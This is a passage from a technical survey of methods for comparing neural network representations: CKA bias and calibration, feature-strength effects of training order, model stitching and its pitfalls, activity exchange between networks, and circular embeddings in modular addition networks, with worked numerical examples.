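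They used this method to reexamine a claim that vision and language models develop more similar representations as they improve. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation between ability and a score that counts shared nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. They concluded that the models increasingly place the same inputs near each other, but that there is little evidence they arrange the inputs similarly overall.

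Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that calibrating the maximum score over layers can remove a real trend. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between similarity and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they calibrated the score at a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its direction. It is still unclear whether the overall arrangements converge. Someone comparing two training runs can avoid the dispute by choosing the layers in advance.

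Bias matters less when both runs use the same design and inputs, because the chance level is then about the same for every pair. But if unrelated representations score as high as 0.976, all the scores fall in a very narrow range, and a real difference between two curricula could change the score too little to notice.

Beating chance is also a very low standard for two trained networks. Calibration against shuffled inputs can show that two representations have something in common, but almost any two language models do. Tang and colleagues compared seven language models from different developers or generations, none derived from another, on 200 questions. Debiased CKA scores between these models ranged from 0.61 to 0.80, and the average was still 0.46 when the same architectures had random weights. One small model, Qwen3-1.7b, was slightly more similar to an older and larger Qwen model (0.685)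 than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

### What a high or low score permits us to conclude

To find out whether a curriculum changed the representations, we need to know how much they differ between seeds. Suppose we train five networks in random order and five with the curriculum, then compare one layer at equal loss on the same 10,000 inputs. Suppose also that debiased CKA ranges from 0.88 to 0.93 within each group. If the scores between the groups also fall in that range, we have no evidence of an effect. If they range from 0.70 to 0.75, the curriculum changed the representations.

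The 25 scores between the groups aren't independent, because each network appears in five of them. A fair test is to divide the ten networks into two groups of five in every possible way and check how often the gap is at least as large as the one observed. There are 126 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. With three seeds per recipe there are only ten ways, and even the clearest result would have a p-value of 0.1.

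A low score by this standard means that the two recipes lead to differently arranged representations at that layer, for those inputs. The networks may still behave alike, since Davari and colleagues could lower CKA scores with almost no loss of accuracy. If the Procrustes distance also shows a large difference, the result is less likely to depend on CKA's particular weighting. Even then, the networks could be using the same features at different strengths, which can depend on the order in which each network learned them.

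The difference could also come from training speed, because two networks with equal loss haven't necessarily made equal progress. We can check this by comparing a curriculum network with many checkpoints of a random-order run. If one checkpoint matches it as well as another seed would, the curriculum may only have changed the timing. But picking the best match among many checkpoints can raise the score, as it can with layers, so the comparison between seeds should use the same search over checkpoints.

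A high CKA score means that both networks have similar largest patterns of variation. If the score is as high as it is between networks that differ only in seed, we can reject the claim that the curriculum reorganized the layer's main directions. But we can't conclude that the networks make the same predictions, rely on the same shortcuts or use the same mechanism. A shortcut may occupy a small component, or the evaluation inputs may not trigger it. Conflict tests like those in HANS are better for detecting such differences because they test behavior directly.

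## Networks that learned the same features in a different order

Two networks can compute the same features equally well but differ greatly in how much of their activity represents each one, partly because they learned the features in a different order. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) demonstrated this in small networks. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activity varies most, so these differences can lower the score between two networks that give the same answers.

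### One easy feature and one hard feature

The main experiment used a fully connected network with four hidden layers. Its input was a list of random bits, and each of its two outputs gave the value of one feature, meaning a property of the input. The easy feature was the value of a single bit. The hard feature was the sum of four other bits modulo 2, which is 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if even. Flipping any one of the four bits flips the answer, so the network had to combine all of them. The two features were independent, so the network couldn't use one to predict the other.

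The team trained networks in three orders, with ten seeds for each. Some networks learned both features together, some mastered the easy feature before learning the hard one as well, and some mastered the hard feature first. By the end of training, the networks computed both features correctly on held-out inputs, so their accuracy doesn't show which order they followed.

To measure how strongly a network represents a feature, Lampinen and colleagues predict the activity of the last hidden layer from the feature's value alone. The variance explained by the feature is

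R² = 1 − Σₙ ‖hₙ − ĥₙ‖² / Σₙ ‖hₙ − h̄‖²

where hₙ is the layer's activity for input n, h̄ is its average over all inputs, and ĥₙ is the prediction. For a feature with two values, the prediction is simply the average activity over inputs with the same value. The result is 1 if the feature accounts for all the variation in the layer and 0 if it accounts for none. The team fitted the predictions on one set of inputs and tested them on another.

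In the follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues found that when the network learned both features together, the easy one explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered that feature, and it grew especially fast while accuracy on the hard feature was improving.

Training networks on the easy feature first gave almost the same result as training them on both together, since they learn the easy one first anyway. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between the two features. The hard feature initially explained more of the variance, but the easy one overtook it soon after its own training began and stayed ahead. So the training order mattered mainly when it reversed the networks' natural order. If this holds more widely, an easy-to-hard curriculum should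 change the strength of features less than a hard-to-easy one.

This experiment differs a little from an ordinary curriculum, which reorders examples, because the researchers kept the same kind of input throughout and changed which outputs the network had to produce. A curriculum on text would more often change how frequently a feature occurs at each stage, and frequency also affects the feature's strength. In another experiment, features present in 10% of the inputs explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Some of that difference is arithmetic, because a feature present in a share p of inputs has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for 10% and 0.25 for 50%. Even if both features shifted the activity by the same amount, the rare one would contribute 36% as much variance.

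A network can learn one feature first but represent another more strongly. Residual networks trained to name an object's color, texture and shape learned color first, but shape soon took up more of the representation. With the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout (switching off random neurons during training), the small networks ended up slightly biased towards the hard feature. Order also affected transformers that learned features one after another, but the effect near the output looked weaker than in the small networks. It's therefore hard to predict how large the effect would be in a language model.

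### Several ways to encode a hard feature

Learning order explains only part of the gap between the features. A hard feature can also be encoded in several quite different ways, while all the simple ways of representing a single bit are equivalent. The smallest example is XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits, X and Y, is 1. One network might compute it with a neuron for "X or Y" and a neuron for "X and Y", then subtract the second from the first. Another might use a neuron for "X but not Y" and a neuron for "Y but not X", then add them.

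| X | Y | XOR | X or Y | X and Y | X but not Y | Y but not X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first network represents the two middle inputs identically but distinguishes the first input from the last. The second network does the reverse. Each discards a distinction that the other keeps, so no transformation can turn one representation into the other. Their CKA score is only 0.2. In both networks, XOR explains just a third of the variance, and the intermediate steps explain the rest.

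Lampinen and colleagues therefore also measured how much variance was explained by all four bits behind the hard feature, not just by whether their sum was odd. When the network had learned both features together, the easy feature still explained much more variance. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap vanished, and in some cases the hard feature's bits explained slightly more than the easy feature. They concluded that the gap comes from a combination of late learning and multiple encodings.

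This second measure may overstate the hard feature's contribution, because some of the activity it includes may not affect the network's answer. Even before training, the four bits explained more of the variance than the easy feature did, because an untrained network's activity already varies with its input.

### Checking that the network uses both features

A feature that explains 5% of the variance could be a by-product that the network never uses, so the team intervened on one of the networks that had learned both features together. For each feature, they took the difference between the predicted activity with the feature present and with it absent. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference while the network processed the test inputs.

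Pushing the activity along the easy feature's direction could flip the easy answer for every input without changing any of the hard answers. Pushing along the hard feature's direction flipped the hard answers and changed the easy ones only when the push was extremely large. The hard answers needed a smaller push because the hard feature's two values lie closer together. Low variance therefore doesn't mean a feature is unimportant.

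It does make the feature easy to overlook. When the team kept only the two largest principal components of the activity, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance. The team had to keep at least four components to recover the hard feature. As they added more easy features to the task, the hard feature moved to smaller and smaller components.

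The intervention shows that each direction is enough to control its answer, but it doesn't rule out other contributions. Lampinen and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that a strong push on one signal can overwhelm a weaker one that would normally affect the output. Researchers also tend to pick directions to test by looking for strong signals, so they may never test the weak ones.

### Similarity between networks trained on different tasks

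The 2024 study compared networks using representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience that resembles CKA. RSA measures the distance between each network's representations of every pair of inputs, then correlates the two sets of distances.

Lampinen and colleagues trained five networks on each of many pairs of features. Two networks that both computed sums modulo 2 could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple features. Ideally, networks that compute the same features would look the most similar. The results were similar when they measured the angle between representations instead of the distance, and when they used a rank correlation instead of the ordinary one.

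The 2025 paper gives a simpler case. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looks very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained only on the hard feature don't look particularly similar even to each other, possibly because they learned different encodings, as in the XOR example.

These comparisons vary the task rather than the order of training. They show that the network with the most similar representation may be unable to do the whole task. A small calculation shows how a change in strength alone can produce the same error.

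### A CKA example with three networks

Suppose the easy feature a and the hard feature b are independent, and each is +1 or −1 equally often. Three networks represent them as follows:

- Network 1 has the activity (3a, b), so the easy feature explains 9/10 of its variance.
- Network 2 has the activity (a, 3b), so the easy feature explains 1/10 of its variance.
- Network 3 has the activity (a), so it represents only the easy feature.

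Networks 1 and 2 can compute exactly the same outputs. Network 1 recovers a and b by multiplying its two neurons by 1/3 and 1, and network 2 does so by multiplying its neurons by 1 and 1/3. Network 3 can't compute b.

The activity already has an average of zero, so we can skip the centering step of linear CKA. The dot product of two inputs' representations depends only on whether the inputs share the easy feature, the hard feature, both or neither:

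| Two inputs share | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 9 + 1 = 10 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 1 |
| Only the easy feature | 9 − 1 = 8 | 1 − 9 = −8 | 1 |
| Only the hard feature | −9 + 1 = −8 | −1 + 9 = 8 | −1 |
| Neither feature | −9 − 1 = −10 | −1 − 9 = −10 | −1 |

The four cases are equally common, so we can use one of each. For networks 1 and 2, we multiply the entries in each row and add the products:

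10 × 10 + 8 × (−8) + (−8) × 8 + (−10) × (−10) = 72

The squares of network 1's entries add up to 100 + 64 + 64 + 100 = 328, and so do those of network 2. The score is therefore

CKA(1, 2) = 72 / √(328 × 328) = 0.22

For networks 1 and 3, the products add up to 10 + 8 + 8 + 10 = 36, and the squares of network 3's entries add up to 4:

CKA(1, 3) = 36 / √(328 × 4) = 0.99

Networks 1 and 2 compute the same two features, while network 3 computes only one of them. Yet network 1 scores as almost identical to network 3 and very different from network 2. Networks 2 and 3 have a similarity score of only 0.11, although they have as much in common as networks 1 and 3.

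The example exaggerates the effect of reordering in the actual experiment, where the easy feature stayed ahead in every order. The CKA score between the two networks would be 0.98 if reordering only reduced the ratio of the two features' variances from 9:1 to 3:1, and 0.78 if it made the variances equal. Whether anyone would notice such a drop depends on how much the score varies between seeds.

### Why a low score is weak evidence

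The three-network example and the XOR example give similarly low scores, 0.22 and 0.2, for different reasons. Networks 1 and 2 represent the same two quantities at different strengths, and their output weights compensate. The two XOR networks compute different intermediate quantities, so their mechanisms differ at that level of description. We can't tell from the score alone which kind of difference a curriculum has caused, so a low score between a curriculum run and a random-order run is weak evidence of a mechanism effect, even if it is well below the scores between seeds.

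*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) tests the effect of order on CKA more directly. It trains networks on two tasks in opposite orders, then trains both groups for a long time on the same data. Their behavior largely converged, but their CKA scores still depended on which task had come first, even long after the change of task. The paper repeats the experiment with rotated handwritten digits, so that the two histories have the same labels and differ only in the orientation of the images. The lasting difference makes a pure speed effect less likely, at least for the representations. But the difference could consist largely of unequal feature strengths, so it doesn't show that the networks use different algorithms.

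One could use a score that ignores strength. Canonical correlation analysis would give networks 1 and 2 a perfect score, because it ignores any invertible linear transformation. But in a real network, most directions of activity don't affect the answer. The last hidden layer in the main experiment has 64 neurons but feeds only two outputs, so at most two of its 64 dimensions can affect them. A score that weighted every dimension equally would mostly compare irrelevant activity. Lampinen and colleagues therefore doubt that a new metric alone can solve the problem.

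When the features are known, it is better to compare them one at a time. For each network, we can measure the variance explained by each feature, then shift the activations along its direction and check which answers change. If both networks respond the same way after we adjust for the features' strength, the low score gives little reason to think they treat these features differently at that layer. They could still have computed the features differently in earlier layers. For a language model, nobody has a complete list of the features to check.

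The 2025 paper also mentions an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a program calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The program's internal values look nothing like those of the ordinary program, but decrypting them at any step gives the ordinary program's values. Such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, and there is no suggestion that training produces them. The case shows only that two programs can carry out the same steps without similar-looking activity.

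### When the strength of a feature matters

Unequal strength can still affect what a network does when conditions change. Suppose the sign of each neuron determines the answer for its feature, and we add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each neuron in networks 1 and 2. The answer is then wrong about 16% of the time for a feature with strength 1 and about 0.1% of the time for a feature with strength 3. Network 1 makes nearly all its mistakes on the hard feature, while network 2 makes nearly all of them on the easy one. In the real network, a smaller push is enough to flip the hard answers, which points to the same weakness.

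Noise in the weights, unlike noise in the activity, penalizes features that are too strong as well as those that are too weak. Braun and colleagues calculated the effect of weight noise on two-layer linear networks that already fit their data. The expected extra loss grows with the sum of the squared hidden activity and the squared output weights. If a feature has strength s and output weight 1/s, this sum has the form ps² + q/s², where p and q depend on the data and the amount of noise, and it is smallest at one particular strength. Training that rewards tolerance to weight noise should therefore pull networks that learned the features in either order towards the same feature strengths, which should reduce the effect of order on CKA.

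Strength also affects what a network learns next. Suppose we freeze networks 1 and 2 and train a new output on a task where the two features always agree, so either one predicts the label. Starting from zero, gradient descent increases each output weight in proportion to the strength of its feature. Network 1's new weights are therefore in the ratio 3:1. Multiplying them by the strengths gives contributions in the ratio 9:1, so once the output fits the label it is

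z = 0.9a + 0.1b

In network 2 the coefficients are swapped, so z = 0.1a + 0.9b. On a conflict test with a = +1 and b = −1, network 1 gives +0.8 and network 2 gives −0.8. The networks gave identical answers on the old task but give opposite answers on this test because one relies mainly on the easy feature and the other on the hard one.

Lampinen and colleagues found a similar preference when they trained new classifiers on their networks' representations. The easy and hard features predicted the new label equally well. The classifiers relied on both equally when they were only weakly predictive, but strongly preferred the easy feature when both were highly predictive, even though the original network had computed both correctly. A curriculum that changed how strongly a network represents each feature might therefore change which shortcuts it takes after fine-tuning.

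*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) also shows, in a mathematical model, that networks computing the same function can learn differently later. In a simplified version of the model, each input number is multiplied by a first-layer weight w and then by an output weight v, so its effect on the output is wv. An effect of 1 can come from w = 2 and v = 0.5, or from w = 0.5 and v = 2. The relative size of the starting weights in the two layers doesn't affect which function the network learns in pretraining, but it affects the hidden representation. When fine-tuning then starts with new output weights, the difference in hidden representation affects which function the network learns.

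Larger first-layer weights make the network reuse its old features with little change. Smaller ones make it learn a small set of useful features that depends less on what it learned before. In the model, larger weights help if the new task needs all the old features, and smaller weights help if it needs only a few of them.

Anguita and colleagues also tested the idea on a residual network. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in an image collection and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for fifty random choices of classes. Starting with smaller weights in the earlier layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, though not consistently from one reduction to the next. They did not vary the order of the data, so whether a curriculum has a comparable effect remains to be tested.

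A feature's strength may also be a better guide to its importance in a more realistic setting. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 10,000 features in an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Simpler features tended to appear earlier in training and to matter more to the classifier's decisions, although complex ones also affected them. Lampinen and colleagues deliberately made their two features equally important, but features in real data rarely are.

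Language models can also retain information about the order of their training. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a linear classifier can identify from a model's activations which of two successive rounds of fine-tuning a name came from. After further training to state the round directly, the model was right for 79.8% of the names held out from this extra training. A trace of training order can therefore be available to a model's own computations even when its current task doesn't require it, though the paper doesn't claim that models use this information in ordinary operation.

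## Joining half of one network to half of another

Two networks that represent the same features at different strengths can have a low CKA score, even though a simple linear map would turn one representation into the other. In stitching, researchers train such a map to connect half of one network to half of another. But halves that work well together can still rely on entirely different properties of the input, so researchers have looked for stricter tests.

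### How to stitch two networks

Stitching network A to network B takes five steps:

1. Train both networks separately, then freeze their weights.
2. Cut each network at a chosen layer. Keep the early layers of A (the sender) and the late layers of B (the receiver).
3. Place a small connecting layer, the stitch, between them. It is usually an affine map, T(h) = Wh + b, where h is the sender's activity, W is a matrix and b is a list of offsets.
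4. Train only W and b, normally to lower the task's ordinary loss.
5. Measure the combination's accuracy on test data. The drop from B's own accuracy is the stitching penalty.

In image networks, the stitch usually applies the same map at every position, so it can mix the sender's features but can't move information from one part of the image to another.

Stitching gives the right answer for the three networks with activity (3a, b), (a, 3b) and (a), where CKA was misleading. A stitch can turn the first network's activity into the second's by multiplying the two numbers by 1/3 and 3. A stitch can also turn the first into the third, but not the third into the first, because the third network lacks b.

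Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different starting weights. Stitching each pair raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points, whichever layer they used. They also stitched networks that had learned their features without labels to ordinary classifiers. In one such pair, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across the layers, but the error never rose by more than 3 points. They reason that networks with very different internal representations would fail this test. To check that the stitch wasn't learning the task by itself, they tried an untrained sender, and the error rose a lot, especially at later layers.

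Stitching also works between different stages of one training run. Bansal and colleagues took the early layers of a network after 40, 80 and 160 passes through the data and stitched each set to the late layers from pass 80. The combined network performed better the longer the early layers had trained. Two runs that differ only in how fast they learn should therefore be compatible, with a loss in performance mainly when the early layers come from the run that is further behind.

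*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* assumes that the receiver makes the best possible use of its normal input and that the stitch can be any function. A perfect stitch then exists exactly when the sender's representation contains all the information about the label that the receiver's normal input does. A stitch in one direction isn't enough to show that two representations are equivalent, because one may contain everything in the other and more. The paper therefore stitches in both directions, divides each combination's accuracy by the receiver's own accuracy, and reports the lower ratio.

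### Color networks and shape networks

The theorem concerns information about the label, which can come from different properties of the input. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested such a case with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They gave the digits colored backgrounds, with one color for each digit in the "matched" version. They then trained four kinds of network:

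- The matched network learned from images in which color and digit always agreed.
- The shape network had to name the digit, and the colors were random.
- The color network had to name the color, and the digits were random.
- The plain-color network had to name the color of patches without any digit.

The team trained and tested the stitches on matched images, as a researcher who had only that dataset would do. These are the average accuracies over five starting points, with the cut near the input:

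| Network | Alone | As sender to the shape network | As receiver from the shape network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Shape | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Color | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Plain-color | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

The color network passes the stitching test easily, although it learned to ignore shape and the receiver learned to ignore color. The plain-color network and the shape network each improve the other's accuracy when used as the sender. A gain in accuracy therefore can't mean that the sender's representation is better than the receiver's, which is the usual interpretation, because each representation would have to be better than the other. The shape network even improves when stitched to itself, so the stitch must do more than align two representations.

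In the first experiment, the color network's early layers may still pass on the digit's shape, which the receiver could then use. Smith and colleagues ruled this out by stitching the plain-color network to a network that had learned uncolored digits, then training and testing the stitch only on plain color patches, which contain no shapes. The combination reached 100% at every layer, compared with the receiver's 99.0% on its own digits. The receiver had never trained on colors, which is a departure from normal practice. The first experiment follows normal practice but allows leaks, so the two together make a stronger case against stitching.

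Then, instead of using a sender, they picked ten random points in the space of a layer's possible activity, one for each class, and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. This clustered noise was also fully compatible with the shape network.

The same thing happened with larger networks. In the table below, "Stylized" is a version of ImageNet with altered textures, which forces a network to rely more on shape. The birdsong network identifies ten species from pictures of sound frequencies. For that test, the team matched ten ImageNet classes to the ten species.

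| Sender and receiver | First cut | Third cut | Fifth cut | Before the final layer | Accuracy to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to Stylized | 58.4% | 61.5% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized to ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet to birdsong | 15.4% | 25.0% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clustered noise to ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |

In the birdsong result, the combined network beat the receiver only at the last cut. By then, the sender has already sorted its images into classes and the stitch only has to rename them, so the result is less striking than it sounds. The noise result is harder to dismiss because it appears from the third cut onwards.

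### Why separable clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues think these stitches work mainly because the sender's activity forms well-separated clusters, one for each class. Suppose a sender's activity consists of two numbers, and red, green and blue images land near (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The receiver recognizes the digits 0, 1 and 2 from activity near (5, 5), (5, 9) and (8, 5). The affine map

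T(x, y) = (5 + 3y, 5 + 4x)

sends red to 0, green to 1 and blue to 2. Another affine map would send red to 1 and green to 0 equally well. If the receiver chooses the nearest of its three points, the combination makes no mistakes as long as every image lands within 0.5 of its cluster's center. Beyond that distance, the red cluster starts to overlap with the others. The map works whether the clusters came from colors, birdsong or a random number generator.

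With more classes, an affine map can send the cluster centers to any targets, provided no center is a weighted average of the others (with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative). Ten random points in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost always meet this condition. A stitch that applies the same map at every image position has less freedom, which may be one reason early cuts are harder.

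Two further experiments support this explanation. Smith and colleagues cut a digit network in half and stitched it back together with shifted labels, so that an image of a 7 had to come out as an 8. This worked at the later cuts, even though the network represents a 7 and an 8 differently. They also widened the noise clusters, and accuracy with an MNIST receiver fell from 99.7% at a radius of 0.5 to 96.0% at a radius of 1.0. The explanation predicts a drop, but this one was small.

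An untrained sender isn't a reliable safeguard either. Untrained layers keep plain colors apart so well that a linear classifier could identify the colors with 100% accuracy at every depth. Stitching an untrained network to the digit network also gave 100% accuracy on color patches.

This is consistent with the theorem because, on the matched images, color and shape contain the same information about the label. A researcher could instead train and test the stitch on images with random colors, but would first have to know about the shortcut, as with the conflict tests for text classifiers.

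### Matching activity instead of labels

Another weakness is that a stitch trained on labels can feed the receiver activity it never gets in normal use. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that late layers of one small residual network could replace much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, stitched layers within a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself. Stitching gave that result for only 64% of the layers in residual networks and 24% in vision transformers. They also trained detectors to recognize unusual activity at each layer, and in many cases these could separate stitched activity almost completely from normal activity.

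Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, which ignores the labels and makes the stitched activity as close as possible to the receiver's normal activity for the same image. With this method, every layer was most similar to itself. Between separately trained residual networks, the combined network's accuracy identified the corresponding layer 66% of the time, compared with 35% when the stitch was trained on labels.

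They still regard a failed label-trained stitch as evidence of a functional difference. Smith and colleagues are more cautious, because a good map may exist that training didn't find. They trained their larger stitches for only 20 passes without tuning, so more training or tuning might fix the failures at the early cuts. A failure is stronger evidence of a difference if the same procedure succeeds between two networks trained with the same recipe from different seeds.

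### Inputs that the sender can't tell apart

Direct matching can still rate two networks as similar when they rely on different cues. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that it gave high similarity at deep layers between an ordinary network and one trained to use a shortcut. They propose that a comparison should also consider which differences in the input don't affect the sender's activations.

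Their method uses identically represented inputs, meaning different inputs that produce almost the same activity in the sender. Let f(x) be the sender's activity for image x. Another image x′ counts as identically represented if

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖ ≤ ρ

for some small ρ. To make x′, the team starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels for 200 steps to bring f(x′) closer to f(x).

Ordinary stitching tests forward compatibility, which is whether the receiver can use the sender's activity. Forward-backward compatibility adds a requirement for images that the sender represents identically. The complete receiver network, given these images directly, must process them much as its late layers do on input from the stitch.

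To test this, Athanasiadis and colleagues replace every training image x with a partner x′. They run the complete receiver network on x′ and train the stitch to reproduce the receiver's output probabilities, its activity at the cut, or its activity at several layers from the cut onwards. They then test the stitched network on ordinary images.

Suppose the sender recognizes cats by a colored pixel that appears in every cat picture, while the receiver recognizes them by their shape. The partner image x′ can contain the pixel without containing a cat, so the receiver won't give the output for "cat". The stitch learns to turn the sender's activity for "cat" into the receiver's output for x′, and the combined network fails on real cat pictures. If both networks use shape, x′ should contain enough of the shape for both to recognize a cat, and the stitch should work.

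Training the stitch on the true labels would defeat the purpose. The sender's activity and the label are both almost the same for x and x′, so the stitch would learn nearly what it learns from ordinary images, and the experiments confirmed this.

In the main test, the receiver was a residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The senders were the receiver itself, a network trained from another seed, a network that had learned its features without labels, and a network trained on images with a pixel shortcut. The team measured how closely the combined network's output probabilities matched those of the complete receiver. With ordinary stitching, agreement was high at the deep layers for all four senders. With the partner images, agreement fell more steeply the more the sender's training differed from the receiver's, and for the shortcut network it soon fell to chance.

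A second test added pixel patterns that were in neither network's training data. Ordinary stitches learned to use these patterns, whichever target the team chose. Stitches trained on partner images used them much less, and often hardly at all.

Earlier stitching experiments had found that networks made robust by adversarial training were similar to ordinary ones. Athanasiadis and colleagues found the same when they matched internal activity on ordinary images, but they found clear differences when they used partner images. Agreement was higher between two robust networks than in any other pairing, including two ordinary networks with different seeds. A drop in agreement is therefore evidence that a curriculum led a network to learn different cues only if the drop is larger than the one seen between networks with different seeds.

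This test takes a lot of computation. Making partner images for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, at 200 steps each, takes 10 million image updates for a single cut. Training the network for 200 passes also meant processing 10 million images, although early cuts involve fewer layers. The residual networks had nine cuts, and every new sender needs its own partner images. The team also had to skip the usual random cropping and flipping, because each altered image would have needed its own partner.

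The method assumes that partner images are close enough to identical for the sender, and that ordinary training data lead to a single best stitch. The second assumption is hard to check. With a larger vision transformer, one version of the method failed to find the trivial stitch from a network to itself. None of the three targets was clearly best, since those that gave higher agreement sometimes exploited the unfamiliar patterns more. The experiments covered only image classifiers, and no independent measure of similarity exists to check the results against.

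### Exchanging activity between networks

Stitching replaces all of the receiver's activity at the cut. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, instead exchanges only the part that seems to control behavior, and leaves the rest in place. The method learns a rotation (with a scale factor) for each network, which is meant to collect the relevant activity in the first few coordinates. To transfer that activity from network B to network A, it computes

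h_new = Q_A⁻¹ [(I − D) Q_A h_A + D Q_B h_B]

Here h_A and h_B are the two networks' activity, Q_A and Q_B are the learned rotations, I is the identity matrix, and D keeps the first few coordinates and sets the others to zero. Network A then continues from h_new with its own weights.

Grant's main task was counting. A network receives a series of objects followed by a trigger, and must give one response for each object and then stop. Suppose A has received three objects and B five. If the activity moved from B into A contains the count, A should give five responses. Grant trains the rotations on such predictions and tests them on new exchanges, in both directions between the networks and between two trials of the same network. Grant reports the score for the worst direction.

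High accuracy after stitching shows that some map from A can produce inputs that work for B, while a successful exchange shows that transferred activity can change a network's behavior in a predicted way with the rest of its own activity left in place, and that the same coordinates work in both directions. In Grant's recurrent networks, a stitch could be nearly perfect with only two dimensions, but the exchange needed about four. Stitching is easier because it needs only one workable state for each answer and can use activity in the sender that has no effect on the sender's own behavior.

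The exchange can also reveal differences in mechanism that CKA misses. Grant trained recurrent networks (GRUs) and small transformers on the counting task to over 99.99% accuracy. Exchanges worked well between GRUs with different seeds but poorly between GRUs and transformers, although their hidden states scored as fairly similar on CKA. Earlier work found that a GRU keeps a running count in its hidden state, while these transformers recompute the count at each step from the earlier inputs. Replacing one hidden state in a transformer therefore doesn't replace its count.

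Because the exchange can target a single quantity, it can also compare networks trained on different tasks. Some of Grant's GRUs had to give the remainder after dividing the count by 4, or round the count to the nearest multiple of 3. A single number variable described each network well, but exchanging it between networks with different tasks fell short of the limit set by the within-network results. The networks apparently encoded numbers differently depending on the task, though Grant trained only a few seeds for each task.

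Grant also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-weight language model on either toxic or nontoxic text. Exchanges between two toxic models worked better than exchanges between a toxic and a nontoxic one, but exchanges between two nontoxic models did not work significantly better than the mixed exchanges.

### When the alignment is too flexible

An exchange still depends on a learned alignment, and a more flexible alignment can make almost any two networks look alike. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* proves that allowing more kinds of map can never lower its score for representational similarity. If one layer contains two bits and another contains only their XOR, a nonlinear map can compute the XOR from the two bits. But the calculation then happens in the map, so a match doesn't show whether the first network ever computes XOR. Grant's rotations can't do such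 calculations, so their success is more informative.

Even a rotation can activate a route that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose neuron 1 contains the count, but later layers ignore it. The network takes its count from elsewhere, and its answer is that count plus twice the activity of neuron 2, which is always zero in normal use.

We now take the activity along the diagonal between the two neurons in a trial with five objects and use it to replace the corresponding activity in a trial with three. The neurons' activity is (5, 0) in the five-object trial and (3, 0) in the three-object trial. The replacement adds half the difference, 1, to each neuron in the three-object trial, which gives (4, 1). The answer becomes 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, as predicted. The same calculation works for any two counts, even though the network never used either neuron to count.

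Grant acknowledges that the method isn't guaranteed to remove irrelevant activity, and tries to limit the problem by exchanging as few dimensions as possible. That wouldn't help here, because the diagonal is a single dimension. It is better to check whether the activity after the exchange resembles anything the network produces by itself. In this example it doesn't, because neuron 2 is never active in normal use.

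## Two algorithms for modular addition that may be one

Stitching and exchanges of activity both depend on a learned map, which can be too flexible. If we could work out each network's algorithm from its weights and activity, we could compare the algorithms directly. Researchers have tried this in great detail for modular addition. In 2023, one group described two networks that both answer every question correctly but seem to use different algorithms. In 2025, another group examined the same two networks and concluded that they use the same algorithm.

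### Numbers on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. On a clock face, 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. Most of the experiments here use 59 instead of 12. The network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to 58 and has to choose the remainder of a + b from 59 possible answers. There are only 59² = 3,481 input pairs, so researchers can test a network on all of them.

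The network first turns each number into an embedding, a list of adjustable values (128 of them in many of these experiments). The values start out random, but training often arranges the numbers in a circle, which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls a robust regularity across studies. On a circle of frequency k, the number a has the position

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59

If k = 1, the numbers are in their usual order. If k = 17, the neighbors of 0 are 7 and 52, because 7 × 17 = 119, which is one more than 2 × 59. A network normally uses several circles with different frequencies, each in its own plane of the embedding space.

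### Adding angles or adding vectors

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two ways to get from these circles to the answer. The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found in a transformer, adds the two angles using the identities

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

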